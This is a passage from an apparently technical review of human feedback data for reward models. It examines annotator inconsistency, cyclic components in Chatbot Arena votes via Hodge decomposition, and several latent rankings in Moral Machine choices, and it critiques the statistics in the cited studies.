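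The PRISM count has a similar problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 have identical prompts but only 65 have identical answers, and a person may have good reason to score two different answers differently. A robustness check in the same paper, using the same similarity threshold, found 24,138 of 43,933 pairs inconsistent (55%). PRISM participants rated up to four models' answers to each opening message, which alone could produce 48,066 pairs with the same prompt, so this larger count may consist mostly of different answers to the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, a figure that seems to come from this larger pool.

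### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues take their explanation of these contradictions from research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found only weak correlations on several issues. Many people seemed to be answering at random, which suggested that they had no opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change sharply when "I don't know" becomes an option.

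A constructed preference is one that a person works out when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that many preferences are constructed. People sometimes choose one option over another but rate the other higher. They also choose differently when told that a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told that it has a "10% mortality rate". A constructed preference contains some information about what the person values, but it may not carry over to another wording or context.

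These ideas suggest two main tests. Someone who has a preference should give the same answer when asked again later, and when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues treat failure on the first test as a sign of a non-attitude and failure on the second as a sign of a constructed preference. Passing both does not guarantee that the label means what the developer thinks. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent, but will mislead a developer who meant "emotionally supportive".

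### Forty-four identical exchanges

To test consistency over time, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. This left 44 pairs, with an average gap of 35 points. They sorted the pairs into four categories.

| Category | Pairs | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a standard greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
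| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | The model agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The researchers chose "non-attitude" when they could not think of any preference the exchange might engage, and "constructed preference" when reasonable standards conflicted. A "measurement artifact" is a score that suggests the person misread the answer or misunderstood the task. The last category is for people who seem to have real views that are not yet settled.

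The percentages are shares of the contradictions, not of all labels. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are, because they examined only inconsistent cases. The sample is also small enough for one person to affect the percentages, since the three scores for "Hello" are probably three of the 25 non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the categories from their own reading of each exchange, not from anything the annotators reported. They classified all 18 contradictions about generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 about opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this pattern as support for their categories, but it largely results from their using the type of content to assign them. They concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

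Some of the 44 pairs may not test consistency over time. After the opening turn, PRISM participants saw two answers to each message, both generated by the same model with some randomness, and short answers can easily be identical. Several of the published examples clearly come from the middle of a conversation. In one, a person thanks the model for its advice and scores the same polite reply 100 and 50. If both replies were on one screen, the person may not have noticed that they were identical, or may have felt obliged to score one higher.

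Ratings can also change while choices stay the same. Suppose someone gives answer A 80 and answer B 60 on Monday, then gives A 50 and B 30 on Friday. Both scores would count as inconsistent, but the person prefers A by 20 points each time. A Bradley–Terry reward model uses only the gap, so the change would not affect it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating answers on a scale takes more effort than ranking them and adds some noise to each person's scores.

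### Whether inconsistent annotators are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors in PluriHarms do not average out over many annotators, as errors equally likely in both directions would. They measured each annotator's inconsistency and found that the less consistent half rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. Across all annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. They also report that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. If unstable judgments are biased towards leniency, collecting more labels from the same people will not remove the bias.

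However, this measure uses a person's ratings of all the requests on one theme, such as privacy, rather than repeated ratings of the same request. It divides the variation in those ratings by the variation expected for the same number of requests drawn at random from everything the person rated. A low ratio means that the person gives similar ratings to requests on the same theme.

Giving similar ratings to requests on one theme is not always a sign of good judgment, because the requests can differ greatly in harm. Suppose one request asks how to buy a gun legally and another asks how to buy one on the black market. A person who attends to the details might rate them 5 and 95 and make similar distinctions on every other theme, for a ratio of about 1. A person who reacts to the topic might rate both gun requests above 80 and everything about gardening below 15, for a ratio close to 0. By this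 measure, the second person is more consistent, despite rating a harmless question about guns as very harmful. Lenient annotators may therefore look inconsistent because they read the requests more carefully. The ratio also varied more between themes than between annotators, which suggests that it depends heavily on which requests a theme contains.

The 18.6% figure also needs a correction. It comes from a simulation with random panels of five annotators, in which a rating of 50 separated harmful from harmless. Panels of consistent annotators reversed the overall verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and panels of inconsistent annotators reversed it on 11 requests. The total is 28 requests, or 18.7%, which is probably the source of the headline figure. Li and colleagues also aimed to take 84% of their requests from the middle of the harm range, where a small shift can reverse a majority,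 so a more typical set would probably produce fewer reversals.

The 13-point difference between the two groups of annotators may well be systematic, and a developer who averages both groups' ratings will get a different result from one who uses only the "consistent" half. But the difference is not evidence that people become more lenient when they have no stable preference.

### Two standards without an exchange rate

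The neutral answer about Kanye West is the most interesting case for incommensurable values. The model replied that it had no strong opinion and that judging someone's character requires looking carefully at their conduct over time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this answer can seem either balanced or evasive. They suggest that the person who scored it 87 one time and 54 another used a different standard each time.

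But the person may hold both standards firmly. She may want a model to be even-handed about public figures and to answer the question. The neutral answer does well by the first standard and badly by the second. If she has no fixed rate for trading one against the other, she could judge the answer's balance and directness the same way every time and still have no stable overall score for it.

None of the four categories fits this possibility. She cares about both standards, so it is not a non-attitude, and she has understood the task, so it is not a measurement artifact. Nor is it a genuine preference that has yet to settle, since more reflection might never tell her how to weigh one standard against the other. "Constructed preference" comes closest, but it does not distinguish a person who has no settled standards from one who has two. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers ask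 for separate ratings of each quality or tell annotators which quality matters more. The second remedy would make the scores more consistent by giving annotators a weighting, whether or not they had one of their own.

Separate ratings for balance and directness could help distinguish the explanations. If those ratings stayed the same while her overall score changed, she would be weighing the two standards differently. If they changed too, noise would be a more likely explanation. PRISM participants did rate separate qualities, but only for their favourite model in the opening turn. Even a change in weights would not prove that the two standards have no common measure. She may have wanted a frank opinion in one conversation and a cautious answer in the other, and a reward model given the whole conversation could represent that preference with a single score.

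Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on constructed preferences can be reasonable. They regard picking A over B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference for A. But the resulting Bradley–Terry scores would not distinguish a person who switches between two standards from one who always prefers A but often picks B by mistake. Repeated ratings of one answer also cannot show that two answers are impossible to rank, because that requires comparing the two.

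### Repeated choices

Other researchers have deliberately asked people to repeat their judgments. The test closest to ordinary feedback is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), where people compared chatbot answers to questions from their own past conversations. Ten of them repeated their comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". A hidden score with noise would produce this pattern, although the sample is so small that the difference could be chance. The scale also allowed ties, so some people may have switched to a tie rather than to the other answer.

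People can be consistent with themselves even when they disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale and later rated some of the same pairs in reverse order. Their two ratings for similarity of meaning matched exactly in 19 of 24 cases. Yet agreement between annotators on meaning was low, at 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The number of repeats is small, and similarity is not preference, but the result is a reason not to treat all disagreement between people as noise.

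In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time. Someone who does so 20% of the time will answer a repeated comparison the same way 68% of the time, which matches the rate in the chatbot test.

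The kidney choices were more stable when one patient was better on seven of the eight features than when the advantages were evenly split. People with no fixed way to weigh, say, years of life gained against number of dependent children would behave this way. So would people who choose by a noisy hidden score, because patients with offsetting advantages tend to have similar scores. Keswani and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's other choices and found that choices were indeed less stable when the two patients' scores were close.

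Some participants also relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations from choices alone, and recommend also collecting people's reasons.

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that those reasons may be unreliable. Fifty annotators chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justified their choices. Four times per annotator, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and the annotators failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One annotator rejected an answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised the same answer for its accuracy. The experiment shows that people can sincerely defend a choice they did not make, but not that they would have chosen differently a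 second time, because they never compared the two answers again.

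## Chatbot Arena: a small cyclic component in human votes

Unlike most feedback data, Chatbot Arena has many human votes on the same pairs of models, and enough pairs to form loops. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The leaderboard gives each model one Bradley–Terry score. Xing tested whether any set of such scores fits the votes, and found a small misfit, but one larger than chance would usually produce.

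### Splitting the log odds in two

Bradley–Terry scores can fit the log odds exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop, and real votes never meet that condition exactly. Xing therefore measures how far the votes deviate from this condition, using the Hodge decomposition, which *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) applied to ranking data. The decomposition splits the log odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder.

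In the earlier example, people choose A over B, B over C, and A over C 60% of the time each, with equally many votes on each pair. A 60% rate corresponds to log odds of 0.41, so the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.41.

1. Dividing this sum equally among the three pairs gives 0.14 each, which is the cyclic part.
2. Subtracting the cyclic part leaves 0.27 for A over B, 0.27 for B over C, and 0.54 for A over C. Scores of 0.54, 0.27 and 0 reproduce these numbers.
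3. The squares of the cyclic part add up to 11% of the squares of the original log odds. This is the cyclic share.

For three equally weighted pairs, the cyclic share equals the squared loop sum divided by three times the sum of the squared log odds. This follows from a formula in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (Luo and Liu, 2026). If the rate for A over C were 69%, the share would be zero. At 40%, the majorities would form a cycle and the share would be 100%. At 55%, the share would be 34% even though the majorities would still rank A above B and B above C, so a share above zero is not evidence of a preference cycle.

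When there are many models, the loops overlap and cannot be corrected one at a time. Xing instead finds the scores whose differences fit the log odds with the least squared error, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. The remaining error is the cyclic part.

### How much of the remainder is chance

Xing started from 57,477 battles between 64 models, dropped the ties (31% of the total), and kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Thirty-two models have 31 free scores, so the 74 log odds can differ from those the scores predict in 43 independent ways.

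The average pair has about 200 votes, so a true rate of 50% will often appear as 47% or 53%. These errors do not cancel around loops, so they create a cyclic remainder even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true. To find out how large a remainder to expect, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the real votes and treated them as the true scores. He then simulated 2,000 sets of votes from those scores, each with the same number of votes per pair as the real data, and calculated the cyclic share of each set.

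The simulated votes had an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and only one simulation in twenty exceeded 3.5%. The real votes had a share of 4.2% (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test of the same Bradley–Terry fit gave almost the same result (p = 0.007).

Xing also expressed the misfit as lost information. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote compared with the observed choice rates, but most of this is sampling noise, and he estimates a loss of 0.0013 bits after correcting for it. For a fairly even pair, that is about the loss from predicting 55% when the true rate is 57%. Predicting votes from the scores would therefore work almost as well as knowing the true rate for every pair.

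The result holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It is weaker when each tie counts as half a win for both models (p = 0.06). A voter who cannot rank two answers can declare a tie, so dropping ties removes many of the votes that might involve incomparable answers.

The simulations also treat all votes as independent. If the same people vote repeatedly on a pair, or reuse the same prompt, the real choice rates will vary more than the simulated ones, and the cyclic share will rise even if scores fully explain people's preferences. Luo and Liu examined this problem in a related test of whether all scores are equal. With nine votes per pair, a correlation of 0.10 between votes on the same pair raised the rate of false alarms from 5% to 59%.

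The test uses log odds, so it rejects only Bradley–Terry scores for these data. Xing overstates the result in describing it as a rejection of every scalar score, because a score with a different link to choice rates might fit. The test also does not check whether any majority preferences form a cycle.

### Uneven attention

Xing's proposed explanation is that people examine some pairs more closely than others. In his model, the log odds of choosing A over B are

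habit + attention × (value of A − value of B).

Value is how good the person would judge an answer to be after considering everything relevant. Attention is a number for each pair, and when it is zero the choice does not depend on value. Habit covers other influences, such as a tendency to choose the first answer. Economists derive a similar formula for people who weigh the benefit of choosing well against the effort of gathering information. Xing uses the formula as a working assumption motivated by that theory.

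Voters may split almost evenly between two poems because the poems are about equally good, or between two medical answers because few readers notice a dangerous error in one of them. A Bradley–Terry model gives the two options nearly equal scores in both cases.

If attention is the same for every pair, it only stretches or shrinks the scores, but uneven attention can put them in the wrong order. In Xing's earlier counterexample, A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no habits. People easily notice the difference between B and C but struggle to see the difference between A and C. This uneven attention produces choice rates where every majority is right but Bradley–Terry ranks B above A.

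| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log odds | Choice rate | Log odds without the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | −0.27 |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.33 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 1.07 |

The log odds around the loop sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so the cyclic part is 0.67 per pair. Removing it reverses A's advantage over B and gives scores of 1.33 for B, 1.07 for A and 0 for C. The exact Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order, with a smaller gap between B (1.11) and A (0.98).

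The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If the developer compared B with C only a third as often as the other pairs, A would rank first at the same choice rates.

The cyclic share in this example is 31%, far above the 4.2% in the Arena votes, so reversals this large are unlikely to be common on the leaderboard. A much smaller misfit could still swap the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

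The Arena votes offer little direct support for the attention explanation. The cyclic share exceeds chance most for coding prompts, where careful checking takes effort (8.1% against an expected 4.5%). But this difference is not significant (p = 0.088), and there is no excess for mathematical prompts, which can also be hard to check.

### Why votes cannot separate value, attention and habit

Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, so that the log odds are 0.41. All of these explanations fit equally well:

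- A is better by 0.41, attention is 1, and there is no habit.
- A is better by 4.1, but attention is only 0.1.
- The answers are equally good, and a habit worth 0.41 favours A.
- B is better by 1, attention is 1, and a habit worth 1.41 favours A.

More votes would measure the 60% more precisely but would not help decide between these explanations. Comparing more pairs does not help either, because each new pair adds its own unknown attention and habit. Xing proves that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of habits reproduces all the choice rates exactly. Even without habits, any values that agree with every majority can fit the choice rates, given suitable levels of attention.

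This problem is more basic than the cyclic remainder. A model flexible enough to represent every cycle would still learn only the choice rates, not the values behind them. A good Bradley–Terry fit also doesn't show that the scores measure value. If people give every answer in a familiar format the same bonus, the bonus becomes part of those answers' scores and leaves no cyclic remainder.

Even when a developer knows how low voters' attention is, lower attention means more votes are needed to tell which answer is better. The number grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many votes.

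Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide, and illustrates this with an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference on each of the 31,854 trials. Response times carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while choices carried almost none (0.0001 bits). People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The most sensitive person's choices followed the true difference six times as strongly as the least sensitive person's. That variation could reflect eyesight as well as attention, and judging angles differs from judging answers.

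### Tests on larger Arena releases

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on 1,493,621 Arena battles among 129 models. They estimated scores from half of the battles and checked whether adding information from that half improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the other half, which it should not do if the model is true. With their first choice of what information to add, they rejected the model for chess and tennis but not for the Arena. With a second choice, they rejected it for the Arena too (p = 0.001). Because they tried the second choice after the first did not reject the model, this p-value overstates the evidence somewhat.

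They also compared methods for predicting the next vote. Elo, which updates one score per model after each battle, had an average loss of 0.6607, where lower is better. A method that gives each model several numbers, and can therefore represent cycles, had a loss of 0.6611. Using each pair's past win rate gave 0.6619. The Arena has over 20,000 battles per model, so a lack of data is probably not why the more flexible methods didn't beat Elo. In the card game Hearthstone, the method with several numbers did beat Elo, with a loss of 0.6847 compared with 0.6898.

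In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million votes and found that some of the misfit comes from votes between related models, which are more decisive than the models' scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B beats Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct contests, while their results against the same other models imply 60.3%. The table shows how far the log odds between related models exceed the Bradley–Terry prediction, relative to unrelated models.

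| Relation | Example | Votes from 2023–24 | Votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | Two releases of GPT-4 | 1.37 times | 1.24 times |
| Sizes in one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 1.26 times | 1.15 times |
| Other models from one lab | Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B | 1.12 times | 1.17 times |

The larger set of votes is very strong evidence against equal decisiveness, even after correcting for votes that vary more than independent votes would. The smaller 2025 set is also evidence against it (p = 0.008 after the correction), though the estimates for each relation are uncertain.

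Bakshi and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people pick the better of two answers fairly reliably when the answers differ in only a few details, whereas a choice between very different answers is more a matter of taste. Models whose answers are worded or formatted alike do get more decisive votes. Bakshi and colleagues consider this evidence against the attention account, which they take to predict that similar models are hard to tell apart and get less decisive votes.

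The evidence counts less against a broader version of that account. Similar answers may be easier to compare because their few differences stand out, and Xing's formula allows attention to be high for such pairs. But the broader account would also fit the opposite result, so this result gives it little support. Ties also complicate the interpretation, since voters declare them more often between versions of one model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%). When Bakshi and colleagues included ties in the statistical model, the figure for versions of one model fell from 1.37 to 1.21, while the other two figures barely changed.

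Whatever its cause, this kind of misfit is compatible with a correct ranking. Multiplying a score gap by a positive number changes the size of a majority but never reverses it. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for the 2023–24 votes, no chatbot moved by more than three places. They also tested more flexible models, including a general preference model, which does not assume one score per chatbot. These improved predictions by at most 0.02% overall and did worse than plain scores on pairs left out of training.

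The misfit matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new model beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that the lab could measure this rate to within 3 percentage points with about 260 votes directly comparing the two models. Predictions based on the models' scores against other opponents would remain about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes the lab collected.

Luo and Liu test whether scores explain more of the variation in Arena results than they would if the winner of each comparison were random. In a group of eight models related to Meta's LLaMA, scores explained 79.8%, compared with 26.4% expected from random winners. The remaining 20% is not comparable with Xing's 4.2%, because Luo and Liu fitted one set of scores to results from many languages, with only about 16 votes per pair in each language. Noise and differences between languages therefore both add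 to the remainder. For the GPT and Pythia groups, they could not show that scores explained more than expected by chance.

None of these studies establishes a cycle in the majority votes. Even if the observed win rates of three models formed a cycle, it could easily be due to chance. For example, *Game Arena* (2026) had eight models play the party game Werewolf. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, but the full data contained none.

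Even if no cycle has been established, the majorities may not be transitive. Toyoda points out that a test may fail to reject transitivity only because the data are too weak. His own test can provide positive evidence of transitivity, but it requires the same number of comparisons for every pair. The Arena data do not meet this requirement. Bakshi and colleagues found at least 50 votes, excluding ties, for only 2,650 of the 8,256 possible pairs.

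### From models back to answers

All these tests compare models, whereas a reward model scores individual answers to a given prompt. Pooling votes over prompts can break the Bradley–Terry model even if it is exactly true for each prompt. Suppose models A, B and C do equally well on half of the prompts. On the other half, A's answers score 2 points above B's, and B's score 2 points above C's. Over all prompts, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 83% for the third rate from the first two. A reward model that scored each answer correctly would not have this misfit.

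Pooling over people can have a similar effect, and the two are mixed together in the Arena votes. Bakshi and colleagues allowed each model's score to vary across 20 prompt topics, and related models still received more decisive votes. But prompts within a topic can differ greatly, so this does not rule out an effect of pooling.

The platform's choice of pairs is another limit. The 32 models in Xing's test could form 496 pairs, but only 74 had enough votes to be included. Bakshi and colleagues note that the Arena shows new models especially often, frequently against their predecessors, and they found the largest misfit in those pairs. A different selection of pairs could therefore produce a larger or smaller cyclic share from the same voters.

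Evidence about individual answers is much weaker. Bakshi and colleagues applied their approach to 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, giving each summary its own hidden quality. Votes between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as expected, but only 1.02 times in the part of the data meant for training reward models, where the difference from 1 could be chance. Among machine-written summaries, choices were less decisive when the summaries were more similar, the opposite of the Arena pattern. Bakshi and colleagues regard the result as inconclusive.

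## Moral Machine choices: consistent people and cyclic majorities

Even a well-established cycle in Arena votes could come from voters who are all consistent, and such a cycle is easy to construct from ordinary judgments of text. Suppose three annotators rate three answers to one prompt from 1 to 3 on accuracy, kindness and brevity, and all give the same ratings. They differ only in which quality matters most to them. Ann gives accuracy three times as much weight as each of the other two qualities, Ben does the same with kindness, and Cara with brevity.

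| Answer | Accuracy | Kindness | Brevity | Ann's total | Ben's total | Cara's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. Each annotator has a score for every answer, but no single set of scores can match all three majorities. The average of the three annotators' totals is 10 for every answer.

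### How often random rankings form a cycle

Suppose each of three annotators picks one of the six possible rankings of A, B and C at random, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A majority cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A needs at least two votes for each preference, or at least six in total. A consistent ranking can include at most two of these three preferences, so each annotator must contribute exactly two votes. Only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB include two, and each leaves out a different preference. Each annotator must therefore hold a different one of these rankings, which can happen in 6 ways. The opposite cycle can also arise in 6 ways, so the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%.

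Liu and colleagues found a similar figure for a large population. They simulated random ways of dividing people among the six rankings, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle.

More answers create more opportunities. Ten answers contain 120 triples, so three annotators with random rankings would produce 6.7 cyclic triples on average. Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three annotators and n answers, the chance of at least one cycle is no less than

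1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. We can see why by dividing 300 answers into 100 separate triples. Random rankings order each triple independently, so the chance that three annotators produce no cycle in any of the 100 is (17/18)^100, or 0.3%.

### Whether real annotators meet the assumption

The theorem depends on how people's rankings are distributed. Liu and colleagues prove it first for annotators who each pick at random from all possible rankings, an assumption that social choice theorists call impartial culture. Two such annotators would agree on a pair of answers 50% of the time, but the contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, 73% agreement would mean that about 84% of them favoured the same answer in each pair.

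Liu and colleagues also prove the theorem for the Luce model, which allows for agreement among annotators. Each answer has a positive weight, and each annotator builds a ranking from the top down, choosing among the remaining answers with probability proportional to their weights. The weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds, however many answers there are. For three annotators ranking three answers, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% with equal weights, 2.5% with weights of 4, 2 and 1, and 0.8% with weights of 9, 3 and 1. The theorem still holds because a large enough set of answers contains many triples, including some with nearly equal weights.

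However, the Luce model is an odd basis for an argument against scalar rewards. Under this model, the chance that an annotator ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Scalar scores therefore fit the population's choice rates perfectly. The cycles in the theorem arise only because a few annotators are an imperfect sample of that population. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, fewer than one in a thousand panels of 101 annotators would produce a cycle. Random rankings have the same problem, because the population is then evenly split on every pair and any majority in the sample is due to chance.

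*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) makes a similar point about elections. In its simulations, small samples of voters often produce cycles even when an infinitely large electorate has none. Large real data sets also suggest that disagreement rarely prevents a clear winner. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of elections had a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head to head. The figure was only 37% for rankings of cities. These data are at best a rough guide to annotators, since they include results from Formula 1 and the Tour de France. An election with a Condorcet winner can also have a cycle among the losing options.

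The theorem also doesn't cover disagreements like the one among Ann, Ben and Cara. The Luce model assumes that every annotator draws a ranking from the same distribution, but these three have lasting differences in what they value. In a population split equally into three such groups, more votes would confirm the cycle instead of removing it. The important question is therefore whether feedback comes from groups with different rankings.

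### Fitting several rankings to Moral Machine choices

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should kill if it cannot avoid hitting someone. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for several rankings in these choices. They used scenarios with one person on each side, and treated each combination of a type of person and a crossing signal as one item. They kept 50 items, and also had seven open-weight language models choose repeatedly between each pair.

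Their model contains up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores and its own share of the choices. For each comparison, the model draws one ranking at random according to the shares. The choice is then a coin toss with some probability, and otherwise follows that ranking's scores. Such a mixture can produce a majority cycle, as the rankings of Ann, Ben and Cara do.

To summarise the shares, Chawla and colleagues calculate an effective number of rankings,

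e^(−sum of share × ln share).

Two equal shares give 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4. The human choices gave 2.57, from three rankings:

- One with a share of 59% protects children and pregnant women, at the expense of executives and criminals.
- One with a share of 26% protects law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women.
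- One with a share of 15% is unrelated to the ranking fitted to Google's Gemma 4 31B, which resembles the largest human one.

The language models ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the same task.

These results do not establish that the human choices are inconsistent with a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues ran two tests that could have provided evidence of this, but only on the language models. The first measured how far the models' choice rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. In nearly every case, the shortfall was larger than expected from simulated choices based on one score per item, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The second test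 left out all comparisons of some pairs and predicted them from the rest. Predictions based on several rankings were at least as accurate as those based on one in most of the 28 combinations of model and task.

The human estimate has a narrow interval, from 2.48 to 2.67, but this assumes that the mixture model is correct. When Chawla and colleagues simulated choices from a single ranking, the method recovered its scores almost perfectly, so it does not produce extra rankings by default. But real choices may depart from Bradley–Terry in other ways, and the model could fit those departures by adding rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from errors correlated across items. A misfit also does not always raise the count. For example, Gemma 4 31B has an effective number of 1.00 on the Moral Machine task, yet its choices failed the transitivity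 test.

The three human rankings do not imply a majority cycle either. If people followed them without error, the ranking with a 59% share would decide every majority, so there could be no cycle. A cycle is possible only if people following that ranking are nearly indifferent between some options. For example, suppose they choose A over B only 55% of the time, while people following the other two rankings choose B 80% of the time. B then wins 59% of all choices, even though the largest group favours A. Such reversals could combine into a cycle, but we cannot tell from the shares alone whether they do.

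Several rankings need not reflect several sets of values either. Chawla and colleagues also asked the language models which of two cities has more people, a question with a correct answer. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 on this task. DeepSeek-R1 14B had 2.99, and it placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the largest. They attribute this to persistent mistakes about particular cities. On the Moral Machine task, they interpret several rankings as different values. This is reasonable for rankings as recognisable as the two largest human ones, but the interpretation is based on the content of the rankings rather than their number.

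### Why anonymous choices hide the groups

The human shares are percentages of choices rather than people. The model assigns a ranking to each comparison separately, so a 26% share could mean that 26% of people always protect high-status pedestrians or that everyone does so 26% of the time. In the second case, each person's ranking varies between choices, and this kind of variation could explain some of the results from Tversky's gambles.

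*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite scores to the other half. If one half chooses A over B 90% of the time, the other half does so 10% of the time, and the overall rate is 50%. The same is true of every pair, so if each person makes only one choice, the choices look the same as if everyone were indifferent, no matter how many people are sampled.

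Anonymous choices can also hide which groups are present. In the table, each population has two groups of equal size that rank the answers without error.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | ABC and CBA | ACB and BCA |
| Rate for every pair | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone's second choice | B | C |
| Favourites when people see all three answers | A and C, half each | A and B, half each |

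A developer looking for a compromise would want B in population 1 and C in population 2, but the two populations make identical pairwise choices. Asking people to pick the best of three answers would distinguish the populations. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one such choice per person is enough in general, if there are unlimited people, the answers vary enough, and each person's score is a weighted sum of known features. Best-of-several choices can therefore help to reveal groups, although they cannot reveal a preference cycle.

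Repeated choices by the same person also help measure lasting disagreement. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that lasting disagreement equals twice the difference between how often two people disagree about a pair and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier choice. Their measure runs from 0, when everyone has the same chance of choosing A, to 1, when two equal camps always choose opposite answers. Suppose two people disagree about a pair 50% of the time. If individuals also reverse their own choices 50% of the time, the lasting disagreement is 0. If they reverse them only 10% of the time, it is 0.8. The result assumes that a person's two choices are independent given their stable preference, so a person who remembers the first choice would look more settled than they are.

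The general failure has exceptions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that anonymous pairwise choices almost always determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups. Fang and colleagues give the conditions as at least five answers and data on every pair. Counting the unknowns suggests why five answers are needed. With five answers, each group has 4 free scores, and the share of people in one group is also unknown, which makes 9 unknowns and 10 choice rates. With four answers, there are 7 unknowns and only 6 rates. Two groups of equal size with opposite scores are one of the rare cases that cannot be recovered.

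Chawla and colleagues have far more data of this kind, since 50 items form 1,225 pairs. In simulations, their method recovered up to four rankings well, but did less well with five or when the rankings were similar and numerous. These results depend on choices within each group following the assumed formula. If the formula is wrong, the fitted groups may not correspond to any real ones.

### When a single score respects majorities

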